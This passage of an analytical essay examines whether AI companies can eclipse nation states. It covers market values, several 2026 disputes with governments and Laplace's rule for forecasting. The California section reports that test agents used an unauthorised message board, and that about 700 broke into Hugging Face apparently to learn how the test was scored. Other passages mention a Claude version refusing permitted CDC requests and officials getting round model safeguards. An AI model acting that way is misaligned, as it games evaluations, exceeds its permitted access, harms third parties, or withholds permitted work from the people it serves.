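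Like George Ball in 1967, they proposed that states share authority. They thought technology companies should attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI, though without the full rights of states. Suleyman had an obvious interest in this, and the article openly mentions his company. Part of this has happened, as companies took part in the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, and 16 signed voluntary safety commitments at the next one, in Seoul in May 2024.

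Bremmer and Suleyman describe two dangers that are hard to reconcile. In one, a few companies keep control of AI. In the other, models leak or become small enough for anybody to run. Meta's Llama model, for example, leaked online within days of its release to researchers in 2023. Bremmer and Suleyman point out that governments lose out in both cases. But in the second case companies lose control of the technology too, so they could not use it to eclipse states. The result would be closer to Susan Strange's view that some authority is exercised by nobody.

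The claim about speed was too strong. The EU was still drafting its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it added rules for general-purpose AI models before passing the law in 2024. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The models had changed greatly by then, but duties such as documenting a model and assessing its risks do not depend much on its capabilities.

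In *The Technopolar Paradox* (May 2025), Bremmer concluded that none of the futures he had sketched in 2021 had quite arrived. Companies had not freed themselves from governments, because tariffs, export controls and US-China rivalry had damaged those that depended on open borders, such as Apple. Companies close to Washington, such as Microsoft and the data firm Palantir, were thriving. He now saw the world dividing between China, where the state fully controlled technology companies, and the United States, where technology companies increasingly shaped government policy.

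In the American case, Bremmer had moved from claiming that firms would escape states to claiming that they would direct their home government. He thought men such as Musk had stopped trying to make the state obsolete and were trying to take it over, partly because AI and space technology need government support to grow. Musk had spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024. In return, Bremmer argued, Trump let him run a cost-cutting unit that dismissed tens of thousands of officials and gained access to confidential government data. A Senate report estimated the benefit to Musk at $2.37 billion, mostly in penalties his companies might now escape.

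This was very unusual power for a businessman, but it lasted only about four months. Musk left the government at the end of May, a little over two weeks after the article appeared, and in June he quarrelled publicly with Trump, who suggested cancelling his companies' contracts. In July Congress ended the tax credit that had helped Tesla sell electric cars. Bremmer had warned that the alliance might not last, and he expected the damage to the civil service to outlast it. The two men later reconciled, but Musk's influence had depended on the president's favour, and losing it had put his companies at risk. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in 2026 is also evidence against the idea that technology companies control the government.

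### Four ways to gain or lose power

Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that states and AI companies can strengthen as well as weaken each other, whereas most of this debate has treated power as something that firms and states take from each other. They define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does, and they identify four modes. A company can weaken a state by threatening to move abroad, or strengthen it by supplying surveillance tools. A state can weaken a company with fines and export controls, or strengthen it with subsidies and privileged access to chips and electricity. Singh and Reuel also classify the means of exercising power as political, economic or technical.

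Their example of a company strengthening a state is DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in China in 2023. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's leading models and cost far less, although American export controls limited China's access to advanced chips. Chinese agencies built DeepSeek's models into government services and surveillance systems. Chinese rules require AI output to reflect "core socialist values", so the models avoid subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Officials and state media also presented R1 as proof that American controls had failed.

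DeepSeek could also fit another mode in Singh and Reuel's framework. Its success owed something to the Chinese state, which trains many of the world's AI researchers, and each ministry that builds R1 into its work becomes a little more dependent on the company. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that a company's help can turn into dependence over time, but their framework does not track that change.

Their example of a company weakening states is harder to accept. Russia used Meta's platforms to interfere in the 2016 American election, but Russia was the one trying to weaken the United States, and Meta's algorithms were the means. This is a newer version of what Vernon worried about in 1971, when he warned that states could use firms to reach into one another's territory. Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022.

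Singh and Reuel have no way to measure power, so they can say that both sides gained or lost but not by how much. Almost any outcome fits their framework, a weakness it shares with the revised bargaining model that Eden and her colleagues proposed after the obsolescing bargain. But the framework does help in counting cases, because a list of only fights between firms and states would leave out both DeepSeek and the American government's support for its own AI companies.

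### What AI companies are worth and what they produce

Singh and Reuel note that companies such as Google and OpenAI have market values above the GDP of many small countries. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that private companies got to the geopolitical table before middle-sized countries did, and begins by ranking the chip maker Nvidia's market value just below Germany's GDP and just above Japan's. Comparing value added, which is what GDP measures, gives a very different result. Nvidia made $120.1 billion after tax in its last financial year. Even if tax, wages and depreciation brought its value added to $180 billion, that would be about 4 per cent of Japan's GDP.

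Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best company to measure because it published detailed accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, more than half from the third quarter, according to the market research firm Sacra.

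OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July (that month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at about $100 billion. Sacra gives Anthropic's rate that month as $65 billion, which leaves about $35 billion for OpenAI. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, when it raised $122 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). The table compares Anthropic with two established companies, whose figures come from Fortune (2026), in billions of dollars.

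| Company | Period | Revenue | Net profit or loss | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Last financial year | 215.9 | 120.1 | Over 5,000 (August 2026) |
| Alphabet | Last financial year | 403 | 132 | 4,550 (August 2026) |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | 16.3 | −80.7 | About 1,750 (November 2026) |

A rough version of De Grauwe and Camerman's sum of wages, depreciation and pre-tax profit gives a meaningless figure for what Anthropic produced in the first half of 2026. The company spent $3.15 billion on staff in that period, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Subtracting its loss of $80.7 billion leaves about minus $77.5 billion before depreciation.

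About $72 billion of the loss came from changes in the value of financial instruments, mostly notes that investors could exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $10 billion and can take repayment in a fixed number of shares, worth $10 billion on the day of the loan. If the share price triples, the investor's claim is worth $30 billion, and the company has to record the extra $20 billion as a loss, even though no money leaves the company. Anthropic's loss was large because its market value had risen quickly.

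The operating result, which excludes such items, was a loss of $0.69 billion. Subtracting that loss from wages gives value added before depreciation of about $2.5 billion for the six months. This is somewhat too low, because Anthropic also counted charitable donations as an expense, and donations are not purchases from suppliers. Donations were especially large in the third quarter, when they came to about $2 billion and the operating loss was $0.57 billion. If wages were the same share of revenue as before, value added in that quarter was about $4.7 billion, or roughly $19 billion at an annual rate. Jamaica's economy is slightly larger, and General Motors' value added in 2000 was more than twice as large, even before adjusting for inflation.

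Depreciation could greatly change Anthropic's value added. The company mostly rents its computers, and rent does not count as value added because it is a payment to a supplier. If Anthropic owned the same machines, their cost would appear as depreciation, which does count. One of its leases comes to about $125 billion over five years. Treating those machines as Anthropic's own assets would add about $25 billion a year in depreciation and more than double its value added, even if its operations stayed the same.

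Renting also explains why value added is so much smaller than revenue. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, 55 per cent of its revenue, and most of that became value added at other companies, including cloud providers and chip makers. Parekh calculates that computing costs fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Quiggin's point about suppliers that simply follow a big manufacturer's orders hardly applies to Anthropic, because one of its main suppliers is Google, which is far larger and sells a competing model.

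Investors look past all of this to future profits. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), making the company worth about $1.75 trillion, more than the annual output of the Netherlands. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year and receive no dividends, the company has to be worth about $2.8 trillion in five years. At Alphabet's ratio of market value to annual profit, about 34, Anthropic would need to earn $82 billion a year by 2031, about three-fifths of what Alphabet earns now. Some buyers may instead be betting on a small chance of something much larger, since a one in ten chance of a $28 trillion company is also worth $2.8 trillion.

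These prices rest on guesses about the future, so they can change greatly in a few hours. When DeepSeek's model alarmed investors in January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, though its business had not changed. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares reached $114.99 and then fell to around $95 by the afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That fall cut the company's market value by about $360 billion, more than Finland produces in a year.

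A high market value does help a company raise money, because it can sell shares at that price. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in the November share sale, on top of the $131.7 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But Parekh puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. Even after spending all its cash, it would need nearly $600 billion more from customers, lenders or new investors. Those commitments run for years, but most of its customers pay by use and can leave.

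Private money has also overtaken public money in AI research. Segal contrasts the $3.3 billion that the US government spent on AI research outside defence in the 2025 financial year with the $109 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024. The private figure includes ordinary business investment and the public one excludes military research, so the two are not directly comparable. The gap also reflects a choice, since a government that spends about $7 trillion a year could have put in far more, and Congress provided $39 billion for chip factories in 2022.

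## Disputes between AI companies and governments in 2026

In 2026, the year of Anthropic's record share sale, the American government declared the company a national security risk and made it switch off its newest models. Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon is the year's best-documented dispute between an AI company and a government, because both sides had to give a court their emails and sworn statements.

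### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

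That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin describes the negotiations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough to run a weapon by itself, and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. American agencies can, for example, lawfully buy records of people's movements from data brokers. This matters more when a model can study everyone than when an agency has only enough analysts to study a few hundred people. The Pentagon held that the law already limited what the military could do, and that a supplier should not add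 limits of its own.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said the department had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created for companies through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which conflicted with treating it as too dangerous to use.

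Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

Losing the Pentagon as a customer would have cost Anthropic little. By the third quarter of 2026 it was taking in about $180 million a day, so the two-year agreement was worth about one day's revenue. Hegseth's order to contractors was much more dangerous. Google and Amazon, which supply much of Anthropic's computing, also sell to the military, and the order, taken literally, would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic. More than a hundred business clients contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the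 company told the court it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and struck them down on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included an email that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company. Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, although two days earlier he had written the memo describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

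Michael's memo had also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. By August the government had largely abandoned that argument. Anthropic delivers a finished model that runs on systems the company does not control, and it cannot see what the military asks Claude, alter the model or switch it off. SpaceX, by contrast, ran the satellites that provided Starlink to Ukraine, so it could cut off service. Anthropic also could not check whether the Pentagon was obeying the two prohibitions in their contract. If it learned of a violation, it could only go to court.

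The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached a different conclusion about the other law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI in wartime. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

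That fear has some basis. Training shapes what a model will refuse, and in 2025 a commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it, which would probably reveal ordinary refusals, though perhaps not deliberately hidden ones. But any company could tamper with its model before delivery, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was technically no riskier than its rivals. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic, yet they had cleared the company for top secret work while the same restrictions were in place.

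In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who writes for a think tank allied with Trump, makes the government's case more carefully than Trump or Hegseth did. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the military needs to know that a supplier it depends on won't keep control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but not to stop Google from renting computers to Anthropic.

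Neither court had changed its decision by mid-November. Lin's ruling lets Anthropic keep selling to other agencies and to companies that also work for the military, while the D.C. Circuit's lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

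The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. Officials said in September that they would move all classified AI work off the models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools and had moved Maven, its system for analysing intelligence data, to other models (BBC News Mundo, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, said the change had no effect on operations, though he had a commercial reason to say so because Palantir builds Maven (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The switch took about seven months, roughly one more than Trump had allowed.

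Anthropic kept its terms and lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon avoided those terms by buying from other companies. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the split. In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the safety protections in that deal "safety theater".

The Pentagon could hold out because it had other suppliers. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon and the next best model is worth 95. Anthropic can then insist on terms that reduce Claude's value to the Pentagon by up to 5 before switching becomes the better choice. If the next best model is worth only 40, Anthropic can insist on terms that reduce Claude's value by up to 60.

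Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, was closer to that second situation. It was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. That month Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was already using it.

### The order to cut off foreigners

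On 9 June Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later it received an American export control order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. Anthropic complained that officials had not explained the security concern (AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). The Commerce Department issued the order after officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026).

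The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even when it happens on American soil. A website can usually detect which country a user is in, but not the user's citizenship. This is presumably why Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic obeyed the order, although *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called it disproportionate.

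The June order gave other countries a reason to avoid American AI, even though Trump had told officials less than a year earlier to promote its export. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Earlier that month, the European Commission and Canada had each announced plans for alternatives to the big American companies, so the order strengthened a policy they already had.

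When the US government banned deliveries for the Siberian pipeline in 1982, European governments could order local factories to ship the goods anyway. In 2026 they had no local supplier they could order to do the same. Adam Segal had worried that AI companies might cut off weaker states in a dispute. In the 2026 case a company did cut them off, but its home government ordered it to, and the company objected.

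The order does not seem to have hurt Anthropic for long, since the company's revenue grew quickly over the summer. Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described the model in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026).

### Lunch with heads of government

Five days after the June order, Amodei was due at a working lunch in France at the summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. The other leading guests were Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google leaders to meet at G7 summit* (The News International, 2026) reported that the French presidential office had announced the invitations, and said it was rare for such fierce competitors to share a room. OpenAI said only that it planned to discuss AI in general terms.

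The lunch looks like a step toward including technology companies in international summits, as Bremmer and Suleyman had wanted, but the rest of the guest list suggests that governments still think of companies in terms of nationality. Chan names six smaller companies, one for each G7 member other than the United States: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain.

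The talks took place while governments were debating how to depend less on American companies, according to Europe Sun's *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders*. A working lunch gives guests a chance to persuade governments, which other companies would value highly, but no vote on what those governments do afterwards.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost in Washington, Amodei went to the White House and signed an agreement with Trump. The other signers were the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check whether they work, and each create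 a board committee to study the auditors' reports.

The arrangement resembles financial auditing, except that the law requires listed companies to have their finances audited, while AI audits rest mostly on the companies' promises. American consumer agencies do sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). He planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

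Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States was sticking to self-regulation. In this episode, a government came closest to adopting the companies' terms. Most of the signers had made similar voluntary promises at the Seoul summit in 2024. Trump said he would consult the industry before picking someone to oversee the accord. He also backed building data centres rapidly, which many communities oppose.

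It is hard to tell how much the companies influenced the choice of a voluntary accord. Trump wanted fast growth from AI, and most of the companies wanted few binding rules, so he might have made the same choice without any lobbying. Not all six companies got what they wanted. Amodei, who had been one of the most vocal advocates of slowing AI development, said at the White House that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion". The accord also left open the possibility of turning its steps into law. Belgium's use of the OECD's voluntary guidelines against Badger in 1977 suggests that such promises can sometimes help a determined government later.

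### China's draft export list

On 16 October China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Under the draft, a company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would have a simpler licensing process.

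Under the Chinese draft, a company would need a licence to let a bank in São Paulo run a restricted model on the bank's own computers, but not to let the bank use the model through the company's website. Washington's June order covered website use too, since it stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models at all. Companies lose fewer customers under the Chinese approach. It also keeps the models where Beijing can control them, because a company can end access to a website at any time but nobody in China can easily retrieve a model from a computer in Brazil.

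Beijing has used the same list before. In August 2020, a few weeks after Trump first ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to its export controls. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to hand over the algorithm in a sale that Washington was demanding, which left it caught between two governments, as Fruehauf had been in 1965.

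The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The list was still a draft at last report, but companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). The exemptions suit Chinese companies, whose open models are the best in the world, and may reflect what they asked for. But the exemptions also suit the government, which wants Chinese AI widely used abroad, so the draft is poor evidence of who influenced whom.

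### California against OpenAI

OpenAI's main legal trouble came from the state where it has its headquarters. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. It also found that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be after information on how the test was scored.

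OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and says its stricter safety requirements now slow its releases. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The case is at an early stage, so it is evidence that a government can bring such a claim, but not yet that it can win.

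California already had some leverage. In October 2025 its attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. In return, OpenAI made promises on safety and committed to stay in the state, so it cannot easily threaten to leave.

In Arthur Miller's American precedent, the federal government began regulating big companies because individual states no longer could. In 2026, by contrast, a state went to court seven weeks after the federal government had settled for voluntary promises. The break-in also fits poorly with the idea of a firm eclipsing a state, because OpenAI did not choose to attack Hugging Face, and for a while nobody controlled what the agents were doing. Susan Strange's worry about power that nobody exercises describes this better than the predictions about powerful firms do.

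### Whether to hand decisions to AI

In November, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to AI systems far more capable than themselves. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and Altman both publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

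Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

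Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes. A self-driving car that brakes for a child makes a life-critical decision, but lawmakers have decided which cars may drive themselves. The distinction is less clear when the task is itself a public one. An AI system that decides thousands of benefit claims a day is completing a task, but if officials no longer check its decisions, it is also doing some of the governing. The same difficulty had arisen in the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic insisted that Claude should not choose whom to kill.

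The executives were competitors, and Anthropic had just sold its shares to the public, so each had a commercial reason to appear more responsible than the others, and such statements are not binding. But if governments came to rely on AI systems for their decisions, the companies that train those systems could gain influence that none of the earlier predictions considered, even if they never won a dispute with a state.

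### Compulsion and consent

The six episodes differ in whether a government forced a company to act or accepted what the company was offering.

| Episode | Did a government compel the company? | Did a government adopt the company's terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic | No. It excluded the company after failing to change its terms | The Pentagon refused them, but other agencies sought Mythos, whose release Anthropic controlled |
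| June order on Anthropic's models | Yes, almost at once | No |
| G7 lunch | No | No |
| White House accord | No | Largely, though Anthropic wanted more |
| China's draft controls | Yes, through registration, with licences to follow | Unclear, since the exemptions suit both sides |
| California and OpenAI | Not yet | No |

Economic size made little difference to these results. Anthropic's revenue let it survive losing the Pentagon as a customer but didn't help against the Commerce Department, which only had to issue an order. No company tried to escape the law. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon by asking judges to apply American law to American officials, and it won more in court than it had in negotiation. Washington and Beijing both claimed authority over what their companies do abroad.

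In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon failed to get Claude without restrictions, but it ensured that no supplier's terms limited it in this way. Anthropic kept its terms but lost the Pentagon as a customer. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and he told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's objections. If that is true, the government got its way with several other companies without a public dispute.

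The companies have taken on work that states might otherwise do. Under the White House accord they arrange their own safety checks. In April Anthropic decided who could use a model with serious military potential, much as governments license arms exports. In June the Commerce Department took over a similar decision in a single day, so the state still had this power. But it used the power crudely, shutting out American hospitals and banks along with everyone else, which suggests that officials had the authority to regulate these models before they had worked out how. None of the companies claimed a right to use force. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, but Anthropic was refusing to let its product do certain things, and the Pentagon could do them without it.

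There is some evidence that companies shape American policy, but not that they control it. The accord and Trump's support for data centres gave most of the industry what it wanted, and OpenAI gained business when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. Lin's account does not suggest that a rival arranged the break. The emails and public statements suggest instead that officials were angry about Anthropic's criticism.

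The government came closest to acting against its declared aims when some officials pursued Mythos while others defended in court the claim that its maker, Anthropic, was a security risk. The officials who pursued the model seem to have wanted it because it was useful, not because Anthropic had lobbied them, so this is evidence that the government depended on the company more than that the company directed it. The companies also disagreed about the main question before the government, which was how fast AI should advance. Amodei was calling for a slowdown while others were building as fast as they could, so any policy on the pace of AI was bound to disappoint at least one of the companies that signed the accord.

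## What the failed predictions can and cannot show

George Ball, Arthur Miller and Kenichi Ohmae all expected the nation state to fade, and it has not. Governments still tax and regulate the largest companies, and in June 2026 one government made an AI company switch off its newest models. A sceptic can therefore argue that such predictions always fail, and that the prediction about AI companies will too.

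The argument from failed predictions deserves some weight, but turning it into a probability requires choosing which past cases to include and what counts as failure. Reasonable people make these choices differently, and depending on them, the same simple formula gives probabilities from about one in 12,000 to better than even.

### Many classes, many answers

Daniel Kahneman's method starts from what usually happens in similar cases, but the same case can be grouped with others in many ways, and different groups can lead to different predictions. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of meeting a bear, which belongs both to land mammals, most of which are not dangerous, and to predators, most of which are.

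Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event's probability depends on the class one puts it in, and the right class is often not obvious. The problem is plainest when probability is defined as frequency, meaning how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that rival definitions have their own versions of it, including the definition of probability as a person's degree of belief.

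A hiker judging the danger of a bear can mostly avoid this problem by choosing a narrower class, since records of encounters with bears are a much better guide than facts about mammals. A narrower class helps a forecaster less with AI companies, because only a handful build the most capable general AI models and we don't yet know how any of them will turn out. A wider class has more cases, but they are less similar to these companies.

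*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million drivers, for example, can check whether its forecasts hold up for young drivers, rural drivers and drivers of old cars. Nobody can check a forecast about AI companies this way, because the arrival of AI is a single case.

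AI companies are large multinational firms, and no such firm has replaced the government of a rich country. They also do something governments want and cannot easily do for themselves, as did the trading companies that once ruled much of India and Indonesia.

### Laplace's rule

A forecaster who accepts the earlier predictions as the right reference class can estimate a probability from their record with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If something has happened S times in T trials, the chance that it will happen on the next trial is (S + 1)/(T + 2). Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, an example the philosopher Norton recounts. If history is 5,000 years long, the sun has risen about 1.8 million times in a row, and the rule gives a chance of about one in 1.8 million that it will not rise tomorrow.

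The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures low values of p are more likely than high ones. Averaging p with each value weighted by (1 − p)ⁿ gives 1/(n + 2), which is the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

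The predictions about multinationals around 1970, the borderless economy in the 1990s and technology platforms in the 2010s can count as three trials. None has come true, so by Laplace's rule of succession a fourth has a chance of (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20 per cent. But the estimate depends on what counts as a trial. If each firm is a trial and none of the world's 500 largest has eclipsed a state, the chance for one more firm is 1/502, or about 0.2 per cent.

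Those two answers are to slightly different questions, because there are several AI companies and any of them might succeed. If there are five, the chance that all of them fail is 501/502 × 502/503 × 503/504 × 504/505 × 505/506. This simplifies to 501/506, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 5/506, or about 1 per cent. That is still about a twentieth of the answer from counting waves.

Counting time doesn't remove the difficulty. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If a decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also have none. If each year is a trial, the chance is 11/21, a little over half, even though the evidence is the same.

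They propose a formula that gives the same answer in any unit of time. After T years without an event, the chance of another t years without it is 1/(1 + t/T). Ball's article came out 59 years ago, so the formula gives a chance of 10/69, or 14 per cent, that firms will eclipse states within the next ten years. Counting instead from the first modern multinationals, about 140 years ago, gives about 7 per cent.

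| What the forecaster counts | Record | Chance of an eclipse |
|---|---|---|
| Waves of prediction | 0 in 3 | 20% for the next wave |
| The 500 largest firms | 0 in 500 | 1% that at least one of five more firms succeeds |
| All 60,000 multinationals of the late 1990s | 0 in 60,000 | 0.008% that at least one of five more firms succeeds |
| Years since 1967 | 0 in 59 | 14% in the next ten years |
| Years since the first modern multinationals | 0 in about 140 | 7% in the next ten years |

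Counting waves gives such a high answer mainly because Laplace's rule starts at 50 per cent before any trials. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, another LessWrong post, points out that this exaggerates the chance of things that have never happened. The rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after a second country acquired the bomb. The post recommends starting from a more sensible figure, preferably one based on comparable cases.

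If a forecaster starts at 1 per cent, and holds that estimate as firmly as if it came from 100 earlier trials, three failures lower it to 1/103, or 0.97 per cent. Three trials are too few to change the estimate much. With 500 firms as the trials, the same starting point gives 1/600, close to the result from Laplace's rule, so the starting point hardly matters.

The 500 largest firms were not 500 independent trials, so their failure to eclipse nation states is less reassuring than 500 independent failures would be. They operated in the same decades, under the same few powerful governments. If those governments were strong, all 500 firms would have failed for the same reason. Similarly, if 500 houses beside a river stay dry in a year with hardly any rain, their owners learn very little about how likely the houses are to flood in a wet year. In the extreme case, the 500 firms amount to a single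 trial, for which Laplace's rule gives a 1/3 chance that the next trial succeeds.

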